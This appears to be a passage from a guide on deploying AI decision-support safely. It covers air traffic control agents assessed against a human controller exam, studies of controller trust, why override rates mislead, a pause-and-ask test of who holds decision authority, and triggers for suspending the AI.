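The agents work in a digital twin of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. Pepper, Keane and colleagues built it from records of more than 20 million flights and describe it in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026). The twin covers 32 sectors, the blocks of airspace that controllers divide among themselves. Two aircraft of the same type can climb or descend differently because of their weight, the wind or the airline's procedures, so the twin generates a range of plausible flight paths. An agent trained on perfectly predictable traffic might do badly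 with real aircraft.

For the assessment, the twin reproduces a fictional sector from NATS's training college. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the assessment was adapted from the college's five-month basic course, which follows legal requirements for training controllers. Agents can practise on about 30 exercises, but the exam exercises are hidden from them, as they are from human trainees.

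Each agent controls traffic in three 30-minute exam exercises. An instructor watches each exercise, writes a report and grades each competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then considers the three reports together and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. The assessor may excuse a small, isolated error but looks for repeated ones, and an agent must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

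Two agents took the exam in January 2025. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts, while Falcon searches for the most efficient safe plan. A revised Hawk took it again in August.

| Competency | What the agent must do | Falcon, January | Hawk, January | Hawk, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keep aircraft 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart, and ensure that they will stay apart | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
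| Controlling | Give accurate and timely instructions | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Foresee conflicts and prepare for them | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination | Hand over aircraft to the next sector as agreed | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

The assessor noted that both agents kept aircraft the required distance apart, so their safety grades may look harsh. But controllers must also ensure separation, which means giving instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if a pilot responded late or the wind changed. The assessor noted that Hawk failed to do this six times and gave one unsafe instruction.

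Judging technique as well as results makes sense because the exam's three exercises last only 90 minutes in total. By a standard statistical rule, an agent that causes no loss of separation in that time could still average as many as two an hour.

The developers also used the written reports to make improvements. After the assessor criticised Hawk's short-term planning in January, they changed it to identify conflicts earlier, and the August report praised its forward planning. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS says the team had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time, which contributed to its failure. Cannon attributes this to processing power rather than the agent's logic, but either problem would have the same effect on a controller waiting for advice.

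The grades depend on human judgement, so Carvell and colleagues checked whether instructors agreed. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded runs by trainees and agents. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, far above chance but well short of full agreement, which is a good reason to have a separate assessor. The instructors' scores were about as consistent for agents as for people.

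A pass would not show that an agent is ready for live traffic, since a human who passes this course only moves on to advanced training. The framework leaves out communication and human factors, which the college also grades, and fixes the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance. It leaves emergencies such as radio failure to later work. Pepper and colleagues have tested the twin's accuracy on its own, but not yet how the twin and an agent behave together.

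An exam designed for people may also reveal less about software. An instructor can expect a trainee who controls well to have common sense in situations the exam doesn't cover, but an agent may have learned only what the exercises require.

The agents controlled the traffic themselves, which is the biggest gap for a designer of the translation layer. No human controller had to decide whether to accept their advice, so even a perfect score would leave the message, the approval step and the authority map untested.

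Aerospace America describes plans for silent running, in which an agent will direct simulated aircraft while controllers direct the real ones, so that researchers can compare their instructions. Once the agent's instructions differ from the controllers', the simulated traffic will no longer match the real traffic, and the comparison will depend on how well the simulation predicts what would have happened if real aircraft had followed the agent.

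### How controllers decide what to trust

Two studies from November 2026 examined what controllers would need to work with such agents. For the main study, reported in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and interviewed them about what they had seen. The controllers were using their existing tools, not AI agents.

Controllers continually adjusted how much they trusted one another. They used shortcuts and unspoken agreements with experienced colleagues whose style they knew. They were more cautious with a newcomer, stating their intentions and relying on the training and licensing that had qualified the newcomer.

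They treated their tools in a similar way, learning from experience and from colleagues where a tool was likely to be wrong and comparing it with other tools when in doubt. They are trained never to rely solely on a tool when making a decision. Experience may be a less reliable guide to AI that suppliers update often, since an update could change how a familiar tool behaves without any visible sign.

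In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching the agents Hawk and Falcon direct simulated traffic. The display highlighted the other aircraft each agent was taking into account, and Falcon's display also showed its plans.

This helped controllers find mistakes. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as a risk because another was catching up with it, but the controllers considered it irrelevant because the speeds differed by only 12 knots. Falcon's plans gave them more information but were harder to interpret. The controllers judged an agent by whether it controlled traffic competently, and seeing its reasoning did not make them trust it. One described growing more negative as an agent repeated the same failure.

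These findings are preliminary, and neither paper reports how many controllers took part. The controllers who watched Hawk and Falcon were not responsible for the traffic, and they might accept more or less advice when busy with real aircraft. Still, the studies are a good reason to let staff watch an AI make mistakes in simulation before they have to rely on it.

### Why the override rate misleads

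How much people trust the AI does not show whether they follow the right advice. Counting how often staff override it, as many companies would do instead, can be just as misleading.

Suppose two teams receive the same 200 recommendations, 20 of which are wrong. Assume that overriding wrong advice always corrects an error and overriding right advice always causes one.

| | Team A | Team B | Accepting everything |
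|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden, out of 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Right recommendations overridden, out of 180 | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| AI errors that remain | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| New errors by the team | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Total errors | 4 | 36 | 20 |

Team B makes nine times as many errors as team A, and would have done better by accepting all the advice. A manager might still think that both teams are doing well, because each overrides 10% of the advice, which matches the share that is wrong.

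A company therefore needs two figures, the share of wrong advice that staff reject and the share of right advice that they accept. Team A rejects 90% of wrong advice and accepts 99% of right advice, while team B rejects 10% and accepts 90%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes the same distinction between over-reliance and under-reliance, and excludes studies that measured only agreement with the AI or changes of mind. Of the 22 studies that met its standard, 20 tested novices, so the typical results may not apply to experienced operators. A compliance rate, like the one for pilots and TCAS advisories, also measures only agreement, which is a weakness unless the advice is almost always right.

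Real results can also look better until testers separate the cases where the model was right from those where it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

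Peh and colleagues add that a test should establish how well someone could do by simply passing on the AI's answer, which they call the AI floor. In the invented test the floor is 90%, so a pass mark of 85% would admit an operator who never reads the advice. Team A's overall accuracy of 98% is above the floor, while team B's 82% is below it.

In a simulation, testers know which recommendations are wrong because they planted the errors. In daily use, nobody knows at first, so the company can ask an independent expert to recheck a random sample of both accepted and rejected advice. Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty, since catching 18 of 20 errors is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Operators may also look harder for mistakes when they know someone has planted them.

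### A test for ambiguous authority

A tester can also use a simulation to check whether people know whose decision it is. The tester pauses the simulation at an unexpected moment, hides the screens and asks each person separately, "Who decides this now?" Suppose the tester does this twice in the control room.

| Person asked | Who decides whether to switch? | Who decides whether to buy the 60 MW? |
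|---|---|---|
| Desk operator | Desk operator | Shift supervisor |
| Shift supervisor | Shift supervisor | Desk operator |
| Field engineer | Shift supervisor | Shift supervisor |
| AI support engineer | Desk operator | Shift supervisor |
| **Correct answer on the authority map** | **Desk operator** | **Shift supervisor** |
| **Pairs of people who agree** | **2 of 6** | **3 of 6** |
| **Answers that match the map** | **2 of 4** | **3 of 4** |

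The scores are higher for the purchase than for the switching, but the problem with the purchase may be more serious. Only the supervisor gives the wrong answer, but the supervisor is the person who has to make the decision, so nobody thinks it is theirs. Two people claim the switching decision. A tester should therefore check who claims each decision as well as how many people agree.

The test alone cannot detect nominal authority, because everyone may correctly name an operator who has no real choice. The tester should also ask the operator which options she still has and how long each will remain available.

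The method comes from research on situation awareness, a person's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. In an established technique called SAGAT, researchers pause a simulation and ask people about it. In a related method, SPAM, they ask questions while the task continues. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* explains that SAGAT detects differences better when the pauses come at random times, and that each question should have a clear right or wrong answer. The authority map provides those answers.

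*Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. But these results concern awareness in general, and nobody appears to have validated the authority test described here. To validate it, researchers would need to show that low scores predict delays, duplicate actions or errors.

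The closest precedent is *Measuring situation awareness and team effectiveness in pediatric acute care*. In 49% of its scenarios, the medical team did not agree on who was leading. In 22%, the appointed leader did not know they were the leader, usually because a consultant had joined without discussing the role. Confusion about authority can therefore be common even among trained professionals, at least in an emergency when a senior person arrives.

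*The red hat*, a study of maternity teams, cites research in which staff preferred the leader to be identified by a visible sign rather than a spoken announcement. A control room could similarly display the current decision-maker's name beside each open warning.

### When to suspend or redesign the system

A company should decide before launch which results would make it stop using the arrangement, because after launch it will have savings to protect and reasons to explain each failure away.

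| Trigger | Response | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI recommends switching where a crew is working | Suspend all switching advice at once | Shift supervisor |
| The AI's limit for a line differs from the maintenance log | Suspend advice about that line until someone corrects the limit | Shift supervisor |
| The supplier changes the model | Return to silent running and repeat the simulation | Shift supervisor, on the support engineer's advice |
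| Operators catch fewer than 16 of 20 planted errors | Redesign the message or the training, and meanwhile allow only advice that is easy to undo | Head of operations |
| Two people claim the same decision, or its owner does not know that it is theirs | Correct the map, the display or the training | Head of operations |

The threshold of 16 is a compromise. Operators who catch 90% of errors on average will fall below it by chance about 4% of the time, while those who catch only 60% will reach it by chance about 5% of the time. A higher threshold would pass fewer weak teams but fail more good ones.

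Suspension can be partial. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist can override a single result, and a committee can restrict the AI to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions, and then informs the technical team and the vendor.

Suspending the AI should be easier than restarting it. The supervisor should be able to suspend it at any hour on reasonable suspicion of a fault. Before anyone restarts it, the head of operations should see evidence that someone has found the cause and that operators have passed the relevant simulation again.

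Under the EU AI Act, stopping a high-risk system must leave it in a safe state. For the invented AI, this means the ordinary alarms still work and operators can still analyse the network themselves. Procter and Rouncefield note that UK controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified, and suggest continued hands-on work to protect against losing skills to AI. The electricity company could schedule regular shifts without the AI to preserve its operators' skills, because a supervisor will hesitate to switch it off if nobody in the room remembers how to work without it.
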